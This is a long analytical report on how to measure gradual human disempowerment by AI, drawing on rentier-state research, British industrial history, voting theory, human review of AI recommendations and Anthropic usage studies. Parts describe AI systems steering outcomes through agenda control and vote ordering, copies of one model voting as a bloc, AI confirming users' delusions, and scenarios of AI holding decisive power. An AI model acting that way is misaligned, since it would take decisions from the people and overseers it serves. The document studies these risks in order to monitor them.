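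Ownership figures do not show who controls a company. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but holds most of the votes because his shares carry extra voting rights. Millions of people own shares through index funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. A country could spread shares in AI companies widely and still leave a few founders and fund managers in charge, so a monitor should publish the distribution of votes next to the distribution of wealth.

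### The people a state needs for office work and force

Governments employ about 18% of all workers in OECD countries. A fall in this share could mean that AI had replaced officials, but also that governments had cut services or hired contractors. The US government lost roughly a tenth of its civilian staff in 2025, mainly because of a political drive to shrink it. A better indicator is the number of staff, including contractors, per unit of work, such as caseworkers per 10,000 benefit claims.

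For police and soldiers, the most important measure is how many people a government needs to use force. In February 1917 the Tsar's government ordered troops in Petrograd to fire on crowds, and it fell within days once the garrison mutinied. Suppose that breaking up a demonstration takes 500 officers, each with a 1% chance of publicly refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. If 20 people with drones can do the same job, the chance falls to 18%, and a government can find 20 loyal people much more easily than 500.

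Kulveit and colleagues point out that a security force also restrains a government because its members come from the population. A government that mistreats their families risks losing their support. Total headcount would not show the loss of this restraint if machines took over the fighting while the army kept its cooks and mechanics. Monitors could instead use published crew sizes and procurement contracts to estimate how many people particular operations need, though governments keep many of the most important details secret.

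### Governments that live on oil

All these indicators assume that institutions treat people worse when they need them less. The best available test of this assumption is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by oil or similar income. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, write that such states "consistently exhibit weaker democratic accountability", but the research is more divided than "consistently" suggests.

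In a 2001 study, Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and several other differences. The pattern extended beyond the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil let governments tax lightly and spend generously, it paid for armies and police, and it brought growth without moving people into the industrial and service jobs where they might organise.

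Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in other lasting ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before drillers found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore used records going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own dependence on resources grew. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

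Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long record mixes two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so it could not free governments from depending on taxes. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data with a break around that time, they found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after it. The reply is persuasive because the theory concerns money that reaches the government, though choosing where to split a series after seeing it always carries some risk of a spurious result.

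Other work narrows the claim. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in 2015 that oil helped dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival groups who would have set up another dictatorship, possibly because it paid for larger military budgets, which has little to do with taxpayers. Anar Ahmadov's review of 29 studies found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but the link varied by region. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) describes how resource booms draw workers out of manufacturing and push up the exchange rate, which hurts a country's other exporters. Oil might therefore also weaken accountability by reducing the number of factories and organised workers.

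The cleanest evidence on taxation itself comes from Jonathan Weigel's experiment with a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods of one city. Only about 12% of owners there paid, but residents demanded more of a say. They became five percentage points more likely to attend a town meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third. The experiment could not show whether the government listened, and a government that taxes people may not. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without giving Saudis an elected parliament.

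Together, the studies suggest that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but they contain much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. *Margin Play* (2026) notes that researchers trace the difference between Norway and Nigeria to institutions built before or alongside oil production. Most countries where AI profits are growing fastest are like Norway in this respect, which is a reason for optimism.

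But Norway still depends on its citizens, most of whom work and pay tax on their wages, and it could not run its schools, courts or army without them. Oil replaced one source of revenue, but AI could also replace teachers, judges' clerks and soldiers. The oil studies therefore test only one of the ways a state might stop needing people, and may understate the combined effect. Most oil states also own their oil, whereas private companies own most AI systems and can threaten to move. A government funded by a few such companies might become more responsive to them and less responsive to citizens.

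### British unions and the vote

Britain during industrialization is a test of the opposite case, because industry needed more and more workers. If being needed gives people influence, workers' legal rights should have grown as factories expanded.

| Date | Change in rights | Wages at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1799–1800 | Parliament bans workers from combining to raise their pay | Growing slowly |
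| 1824–25 | Parliament lifts the ban but keeps strict limits on strikes | Lagging behind output |
| 1832 | Middle-class men gain the vote, and about one man in five in England and Wales now has it | Lagging behind output |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns gain the vote | Now keeping pace with output |
| 1871–75 | Unions gain legal protection, peaceful picketing becomes lawful, and workers no longer face prison for breaking a contract | Rising strongly |
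| 1884 | Many farm workers and miners gain the vote, which about 60% of men now have | Rising strongly |
| 1918 | Nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30 gain the vote | Slow growth before the war |

The legal right to form a union came well before the wage gains, but it was too weak to explain them. The vote came after wages had begun to recover. When workers were worst off, they were numerous but had little influence. In 1842 Parliament refused to consider a petition for the vote signed by more than three million people. From the 1870s, workers' influence and welfare rose together, and each probably helped the other.

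This doesn't fit well with a simple theory of leverage. Crafts estimates that workers received about 59% of national income in 1840, when almost none of them could vote. Employers' need for workers could even make the law harsher on them, and workers gained from being in demand only once they could legally quit. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that when demand for textiles, coal or iron rose, employers prosecuted more workers for leaving their jobs. After Parliament ended these prosecutions in 1875, wages rose faster in the counties where they had been most common.

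Some of the pressure for reform came from people whom employers needed less. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near these riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the next year. The labourers' leverage came from disorder, and most of them did not get the vote until 1884. Workers displaced by AI might have similar leverage, unless AI also makes it easier for governments to put down unrest.

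The 1918 reform fits the theory better, since it followed a war that had needed millions of soldiers. But Parliament denied women under 30 the vote until 1928, though many of them had worked in munitions factories.

British landowners kept their political influence long after they had lost much of their economic importance. By 1860 their rents were a small part of national income, but they still dominated the House of Lords, which could block legislation until 1911. It lost that power after rejecting a budget that taxed land. If AI reduces the need for workers, they too might keep their political rights for decades before losing them. Normal elections ten years after a collapse in the indicators of workers' economic importance would therefore not be enough to show that those rights were safe.

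### Keeping influence without being needed

Retired people are the strongest evidence that a group can keep its political influence when the economy does not need its labor. Few of them work, but they vote in large numbers. Social Security and Medicare, which mostly serve them, made up 37% of federal spending in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2005 to move part of Social Security into private accounts, the Republican-controlled Congress did not pass the plan.

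Comparing pensioners with children, who cannot vote, gives a rough idea of how much the vote matters. Between 1959 and 2023, the official American poverty rate fell from 35% to about 10% for people aged 65 and over, but only from 27% to 15% for children. The comparison is fragile because children have parents who vote, and because a broader measure that includes medical costs and tax credits puts both groups at about 14% in 2023.

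We can't infer from pensioners' experience what would happen if the state needed almost nobody, because the state still needs their working relatives, who expect pensions of their own one day.

Owning property might protect people better than receiving a state payment. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds and *universal basic capital*, which would give everyone a stake in AI companies. If a public fund holds the shares, citizens depend on whoever controls the fund. If citizens hold them directly, a government would have to tax or confiscate the shares to take the income away, but people can also sell them. After Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many soon sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry.

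Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would make people depend on the state instead of the economy. People would still have votes, pensions and property titles, but these rely on officials and courts to honour them, and a government would have less reason to do so once it no longer depended on its citizens' taxes.

*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, before they lose their incentive to look after displaced workers. Such a tax could pay for those workers' support, but it would also lower the human tax share. Even if the tax succeeded in protecting living standards, the lower share would look like a step towards disempowerment. It would correctly show that governments depended less on people for revenue, but only other evidence could show whether people had lost influence as a result.

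Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Alaska's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on a yearly decision by the legislature. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but Alaska has kept paying less than the old formula would give. Alaskans could not protect the payment from cuts, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, but they could still vote out the politicians who had cut it. The legislators who resisted the new governor were also elected.

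A monitor could test which side is right by recording every attempt to cut payments to people who do not work, whether most voters opposed it, and whether it succeeded. The monitor could also track the share of household income that a government could cut off through an ordinary budget. In the United States, government payments make up about 18% of personal income. If that share rose for a decade while the human tax share fell, and unpopular cuts still failed as often as before, voting rights would be protecting people's incomes as the government's economic need for people once did. If such cuts began to succeed, Kulveit and colleagues' case would be much stronger.

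## Measuring who decides

People influence institutions from outside through strikes and taxes. They also influence them from inside when they sit on the board, draft the law or approve the payment, and AI systems could take over those roles. The obvious indicator of this change is AI adoption, such as the percentage of firms or officials that use AI.

### Why adoption is a poor guide

Surveys can easily measure how much people use AI, but not whether it is helping or displacing them. Suppose two architects both use AI for 80% of their drawings. One tells it what the building should look like and rejects whatever doesn't fit, while the other sends clients the first design it produces. An adoption survey would record the same figure for both. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection about programmers, who might let AI write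 all their code and be glad of the help. It recommends interviewing people in each field about how they use AI before interpreting the adoption figures.

Data from AI companies can partly separate the two kinds of use. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) tracks how people use Claude and now measures how much autonomy they give it. In just over half of conversations on the Claude website, people were learning, refining their work or getting feedback. Anthropic found that businesses that connect Claude to their own software mostly hand over whole tasks.

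Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who decides. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which Claude worked on people's code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. People can therefore keep firm direction of the work even when AI does a large amount of it.

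The line between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it is not always clear. If a shop owner asks for a faster website and the AI removes the customer reviews to speed it up, the AI has made a decision about the business. Chat transcripts are also becoming less complete records, and by June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that they no longer fully capture how people use AI.

### Decisions, spending, laws and media

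Besides AI's share of GDP, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more direct indicators: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, the complexity of laws, and how much widely consumed media comes from AI.

Nobody publishes the share of major decisions that people still make, and it would be hard to define. If an AI system drafts a plan to buy a competitor and the directors approve it after ten minutes, company records will show that the directors decided. A statistics office could instead take a random sample of large contracts, investments and dismissals and ask who proposed each one, which alternatives anyone considered, and who could have stopped it.

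Unsupervised spending is easier to count. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced payment systems that identify purchases by AI agents, so card networks should be able to count these purchases. They might not know whether the agent's owner had approved a purchase, and they would miss bank transfers between companies. Direct debits also pay bills without anyone approving each one, so the indicator should include only payments for which the AI chose what to buy or whom to pay.

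Researchers can measure the complexity of laws by counting words and cross-references. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues did this for federal statutes in the United States and Germany and found that both counts had grown substantially between 1994 and 2018. That growth came before capable language models, so a monitor would have to look for a change in the trend. A long law may also be clear, so a more informative test would be to give legislators a bill they had just passed and count how many of ten specific cases they could correctly apply it to without AI help.

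For media, it matters a great deal whether an indicator counts what is produced or what is consumed. Deezer, a music-streaming company, reported in November 2025 that about 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer believed much of that listening was fraudulent. Counting uploads would therefore greatly overstate AI's share of the music people hear. Neither count covers the recommendation systems that choose which human songs people hear.

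*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website about gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and government. This makes trends easier to follow, but a rise in these indicators doesn't by itself show disempowerment, because AI can become more influential without people losing control of it.

### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, offer a way to measure decision-making power itself. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' conflicting preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the same theory to the question of how the public could jointly control AI systems.

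The basic unit of the model is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members, if they agree, settle the outcome of a decision. A *minimal* coalition is a decisive one that would lose its power if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed, meaning which groups have the power to settle a decision
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems

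For example, on a board of five directors that decides by majority, any three can settle a vote. There are ten ways to choose three directors, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace directors.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Fewest people needed to pass a motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
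| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On a five-member committee that needs three votes to pass a motion, two AI members leave people able to pass one on their own only if all three agree. With three AI members, people can't pass anything without an AI vote, and the AI members can pass motions without any human votes. Each added AI member raises the AI share of seats by 20 points, but the number of possible three-person human majorities falls from ten to four, then to one, then to zero. Counting only seats would therefore miss that the first AI member causes the largest drop.

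The model includes three ways people lose power. *Human disenfranchisement* means fewer people take part in decisions. If the board shrank from five people to three, two of them could settle a vote. *AI enfranchisement* means AI systems join the groups that decide, as in the table. *AI agenda control* means AI determines which options reach the people who decide.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consists of AI systems, people no longer have a say in anything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that people might never recover from this. They would have lost skills, removing AI would be costly, and the AI systems would have to agree to give power back.

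To identify this end state, a monitor has to look at who belongs to the coalition and how many kinds of decision it controls, as well as the number of coalitions. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors, but the jurors are not disempowered. Three founders who jointly control a company are also a single minimal coalition, so people can lose their say to other people in the same way.

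### An AI system with a vote

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting director. SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025). It took part in its first meeting in October 2025, according to the fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

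Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI, an AI. If a motion needs five votes, 56 different groups of five members could pass it. Only 21 of those groups are all human, but all 56 would be if a person held SKAI's seat.

The Kazakh government owns the fund, chooses its directors and approves its strategy, and the prime minister chairs the board, so SKAI's vote probably transfers less power than it appears to. The government could presumably remove SKAI at any time. Whoever decides what SKAI reads and how it weighs the evidence may also control its vote in practice, in which case the seat gives one official a second vote rather than giving AI any power. A count of AI seats on a board should therefore come with a description of who can appoint, configure and dismiss the AI members.

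### Choosing the options

Agenda control leaves the number of seats unchanged. Suppose a council of five people must choose among forty bids for a contract, and an AI system cuts the list to three. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, but the councillors never see 37 of the bids. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the three routes because people don't know about the options the AI left out.

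Even an AI system that leaves nothing out can control the result by choosing the order of votes. Suppose three councillors are deciding what to do with a piece of land, and they have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Housing | Park | Data centre |
| Councillor 2 | Park | Data centre | Housing |
| Councillor 3 | Data centre | Housing | Park |

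Housing beats the park by two votes to one, the park beats the data centre, and the data centre beats housing. The council votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third. If the AI system puts housing against the park first, housing wins and then loses to the data centre. If it starts with the park and the data centre, the park wins and then loses to housing. If it starts with the data centre and housing, the data centre wins and then loses to the park. As long as the councillors vote for what they prefer each time, the system can produce any of the three results by choosing the order, even though it has no vote and hides nothing.

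A monitor could test for agenda control by occasionally asking staff to draw up their own shortlist from all the bids, without seeing the AI's. If councillors often chose a bid that the AI had excluded, the AI's shortlists would be affecting the outcome. A human official's shortlists could also affect it, so the monitor should compare the two.

### Several members, one model

Seat-counting also assumes that members decide independently. Suppose a board has three people and two AI members that are copies of one model and always vote the same way. The table of coalitions still shows no winning coalition made up only of AI members, but the copies win whenever at least one person agrees with them.

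Voting theorists measure this kind of power by how often a member's vote would change the result if everyone else voted at random. On a board of five independent members, each vote is decisive 37.5% of the time. When two of the five are copies, their joint vote is decisive 75% of the time, and each person's vote only 25%. With three copies, the figures are 100% and zero.

Copies of the same model may disagree if they have different instructions or information, and models from different companies may agree because they learned from similar data. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A monitor could give every AI member the same set of past decisions and record how often they vote together, then do the same with the human directors.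 If the AI members almost always agreed, it would make sense to count them as one member with several votes.

The same problem affects an all-human board. If all five directors ask the same AI assistant how to vote and follow its advice, every minimal coalition consists only of people, but the assistant's advice determines the outcome.

### Whether the reviewer is really reviewing

Many institutions keep a person in charge by requiring someone to approve what an AI system recommends. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override the recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He puts more weight on trends than on single readings, because each decision to delegate may be reasonable by itself.

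Time per decision can be revealing even when measured only once. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had picked out the claims for rejection. No doctor can read a patient's file in that time. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up routine payments. A long review time is weaker evidence that a person made the decision, since a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it.

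Override rates are harder to interpret. They depend on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how careful the reviewers are:

override rate = (share of bad recommendations × share of those caught) + (share of good recommendations × share of those wrongly rejected)

Consider two agencies that each review 1,000 recommendations and never reject a good one.

| | Agency with good AI and careful reviewers | Agency with poor AI and careless reviewers |
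|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 20 | 180 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Bad decisions that take effect | 2 | 162 |

Both agencies have an override rate of 1.8%. The rate is low at the first because the advice is good, and at the second because reviewers approve almost everything without checking it.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. If AI advice keeps improving like this, careful people should override it less often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new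 users of Claude's programming tool let it work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users may have learned when to trust it or become tired of being asked.

### Planting errors

A monitor could tell the two agencies apart by planting errors that a reviewer ought to catch. Airports already test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If staff at the second agency caught 10 of 100 planted errors, the monitor would know that the low override rate was not evidence of few errors. The monitor could also estimate the number of real errors by dividing the 18 overrides by the 10% catch rate, which gives 180. This works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

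Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests. For the test, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. During each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

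Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after they had seen at least 50 requests. An official who approves AI decisions all day could plausibly follow the same pattern, although the study does not show this.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But the testers knew their work was being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The artificial setting probably does not fully explain such a low catch rate.

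The 97% approval rate leaves out requests that users never see. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Anyone tracking only approvals and refusals would miss the people who had stopped reviewing.

Users of the same tool reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Plans come less often than permission requests, and people can more easily tell whether they want what a plan describes. The difference suggests that an institution could keep more real control by asking people to approve a few important choices instead of hundreds of small steps.

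Experience with a subject makes people less likely to be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

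People can do better than this in a real job. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer model gives child-welfare staff a risk score for each report of abuse or neglect. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores, which accidentally tested staff in the same way as planted errors would. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Staff could check the score against other information about the family, which a reviewer who sees only the AI's own summary cannot do.

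A reviewer may also notice an error and do nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that planted errors tend to test for expected failures and can miss problems with institutional incentives. Staff may fear being blamed for overruling the system, or their managers may respond too slowly to matter. A test should therefore follow each planted error until someone corrects it, and a safeguard should stop the error before it affects a real claimant.

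### Personal decisions in conversations with AI

People also make decisions outside institutions, and some now discuss these decisions with AI systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations on the Claude website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

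They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts in ways that don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

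A transcript is rarely enough to establish what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures *disempowerment potential*: whether a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions, even if it doesn't. A doctor has this kind of potential over a patient, even if she always acts as the patient would wish, because she controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it.

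One version of Claude first filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For example, a conversation could be rated severe for reality distortion potential if the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. Sharma and colleagues also rated factors that might make harm more likely, such as the user being vulnerable or treating the AI as an authority.

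| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in software development | Below 1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
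| Signs that a user had taken an action that did not fit her values | 0.018% |

The severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The 8% figure covers a much wider range of cases, such as regularly asking the AI what to do about a partner. In the most serious examples, people sent romantic messages written entirely by the AI, and some later regretted it. The last two rows are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

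Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, but higher than average when they had adopted distorted beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. These ratings support the worry that an AI system trained to maximise users' satisfaction could serve them badly.

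Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025. This was partly because people discussed more personal subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. The people who leave ratings may have changed too, so the trend doesn't establish that AI systems became more disempowering.

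### What one company's data cannot show

Other AI systems behave differently and attract different users, so the rates for Claude may not apply to them. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations so that other companies could repeat the study. If several companies did so every year with the same instructions and rating model, the results would be much more useful as an indicator.

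The ratings are also imprecise. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could be within one level and still rate a moderate case as severe. Because fewer than one in a thousand cases are severe, fairly few such mistakes could change the rate of severe cases a lot.

The study measured the rate per conversation, not per person. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations a month. A rate of 0.076% means about 15 severe conversations, which could involve 15 people once each or one person every other day. The second case may be much more harmful to that person, but the study examined each conversation separately and cannot distinguish between the two. To do that, researchers would have to follow consenting users over time and find out what they did after the conversations ended.

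Outside researchers are beginning to get access to such data. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Independent access would reduce the worry that a company is evaluating its own product, though it would still cover only that company's users. Researchers also cannot learn from private conversations who makes the decisions in a ministry or a boardroom, and people may fully control their personal lives while having no influence over those decisions.

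### Power as the outcomes a person can reach

Some researchers have tried to define power in a way that would apply to a person, a board or a whole society. The common idea is that people have more power when they can bring about a wider range of outcomes. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called *empowerment* in 2005. When every action has a predictable effect, it comes down to:

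empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes a person can bring about)

Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. If she loses half of those options, it falls to 2 bits. When the effects of her actions are uncertain, empowerment depends on how much her choice can determine what happens next.

Another measure, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. By this measure, $1,000 in cash gives a person more power than a $1,000 restaurant voucher, because cash is useful for nearly any goal and the voucher for only one. This helps with monitoring because nobody has to predict what people will want.

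An average can hide who has the power. If one person can reach 1,024 outcomes and nine others can reach only one each, their average empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if each could choose between two outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that this number does not specify how influence is distributed among people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives measures of human power that take distribution into account, and proposes that AI systems use them to increase people's power and share it fairly between individuals and over time.

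For someone who relies on an AI adviser, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that amounts to:

disempowerment = what she could achieve alone − what she can expect to achieve with the adviser

Suppose a woman could save $200,000 for retirement by herself, but an adviser steers her into expensive funds and she ends up with $170,000. The index measures both outcomes against the goals she had at the start, and her disempowerment is $30,000. If a good adviser had got her to $240,000 instead, her disempowerment would be −$40,000, which means she gained.

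The same paper also measures what she could still secure by her own choices, which tends to shrink as she depends more on the adviser. After ten years of good advice, she might secure only $120,000 without it. Her savings would look excellent while this second figure fell, so a monitor would need both. The paper leaves aside cases in which the adviser changes what she wants.

All these measures are easy to compute in a small mathematical world but very hard for a real person, because nobody can list that person's possible outcomes. They are more useful for checking whether a practical indicator measures the right thing. For instance, a count of people's options can be badly misleading when they don't understand those options. In the LessWrong post's example, an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons.

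Options add to people's power only to the extent that people can predict what each one does. Suppose the remote has 1,024 buttons, each with a different effect. Klyubin's formula gives its owner 10 bits of empowerment. But if she doesn't know what each button does, her chance of getting the outcome she wants is 1 in 1,024, the same as if a stranger pressed a button for her. A pianist has only 88 keys, but she can play what she has in mind because she knows what each key does.

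Monitors can test how many of a system's settings officials really control. Suppose a ministry's benefits system has twenty settings that officials are free to change. A monitor could ask the officials to predict how changing each one would affect a sample of old claims, then make each change, rerun the claims and compare the results with the predictions. If the officials predict correctly for four settings and do no better than guessing for the other sixteen, the ministry really controls four.

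## Combining the indicators and deciding when to raise an alarm

A monitor who tracked prices, pay, health, taxes and control over decisions would have dozens of measures, some of them conflicting. Life expectancy might rise in the same year that officials caught fewer planted errors. The monitor can combine the measures into a single index, which is easy to report, or publish them side by side as a panel and let readers weigh them. Historians have built several such indices for industrial Britain, and their conclusions depended heavily on how they weighted the measures.

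### Composite verdicts on industrial Britain

British cities paid unskilled workers more than the countryside did, but some of the extra pay may only have compensated them for living somewhere filthy. Williamson (1981), in *Urban Disamenities, Dark Satanic Mills, and the British Standard of Living Debate*, estimated how much. He used infant mortality as a proxy for everything unpleasant about a town because it differed more between town and country than death rates at other ages did. He concluded that the cost of unhealthy cities was trivial and took little away from the rise in wages.

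His allowance depends on the premium workers accepted for living in such places. But a labourer with no work at home may accept a small one even when the danger is large, and the infants who died had no say in the move.

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), introduced in 1990, covers more of life. Crafts (1996), in *The Human Development Index*, calculated it for years as far back as 1870, using the UN's 1994 formula:

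HDI = (life expectancy score + education score + income score) ÷ 3

score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The Human Development Index (HDI) scores life expectancy on a scale from 25 years to 85, so Britain in 1870, at 41.3 years, scored 16.3 ÷ 60, or 0.27. It scored 0.62 for education and 0.59 for income, and the average of the three gave it an HDI of 0.493, which the UN would class as low human development. Bolivia scored 0.530 in 1992, although its income per head was little more than half of Britain's in 1870.

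Crafts points out that the choice of minimum and maximum values creates arbitrary trade-offs. An extra $15.56 of income per person raises the HDI by as much as an extra 0.18 years of life, so a year of life is worth about $86, or 2.6% of British income in 1870. If the UN had set the maximum life expectancy at 75 years instead of 85, a year would have been worth $104.

The index gives zero weight to anything it leaves out, including political rights, which Partha Dasgupta and Martin Weale wanted to add, and insecurity, which Engels considered more demoralising than poverty. Pamuk and van Zanden, in *Standards of living*, quote his comparison of English workers with German peasants, who were often poor but "less at the mercy of accident".

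Crafts (1997), in *Some dimensions of the 'quality of life' during the British industrial revolution*, found that judgements about living standards changed with the weight given to each indicator. He thought historians had overemphasised height, and that someone who cared about quality of life as well as wages could still be an optimist about living standards in the period.

*Optimism or pessimism* (Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong, 2021) combines income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into one index. The index falls by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, then rises by nearly 0.7% a year until 1850. In the early period, life expectancy rose by five years, which more than made up for falling real wages, but longer hours and greater inequality outweighed this gain. The HDI and Dasgupta and Weale's index both show improvement over the same decades because they do not fully count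 hours or inequality.

Even people who accept this index can disagree about what it shows. Welfare in 1850 was only 22% higher than in 1760, and Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong say that this does not support an optimistic reading. The American think tank AIER starts in 1800 and reports a 39% rise, larger than the 32% rise in GDP per head. The two figures are consistent if welfare fell by about 12% between 1760 and 1800. Gallardo-Albarrán (2016), *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution*, uses an earlier version of the index that begins in 1781 and finds that real wages typically understate the gain in welfare.

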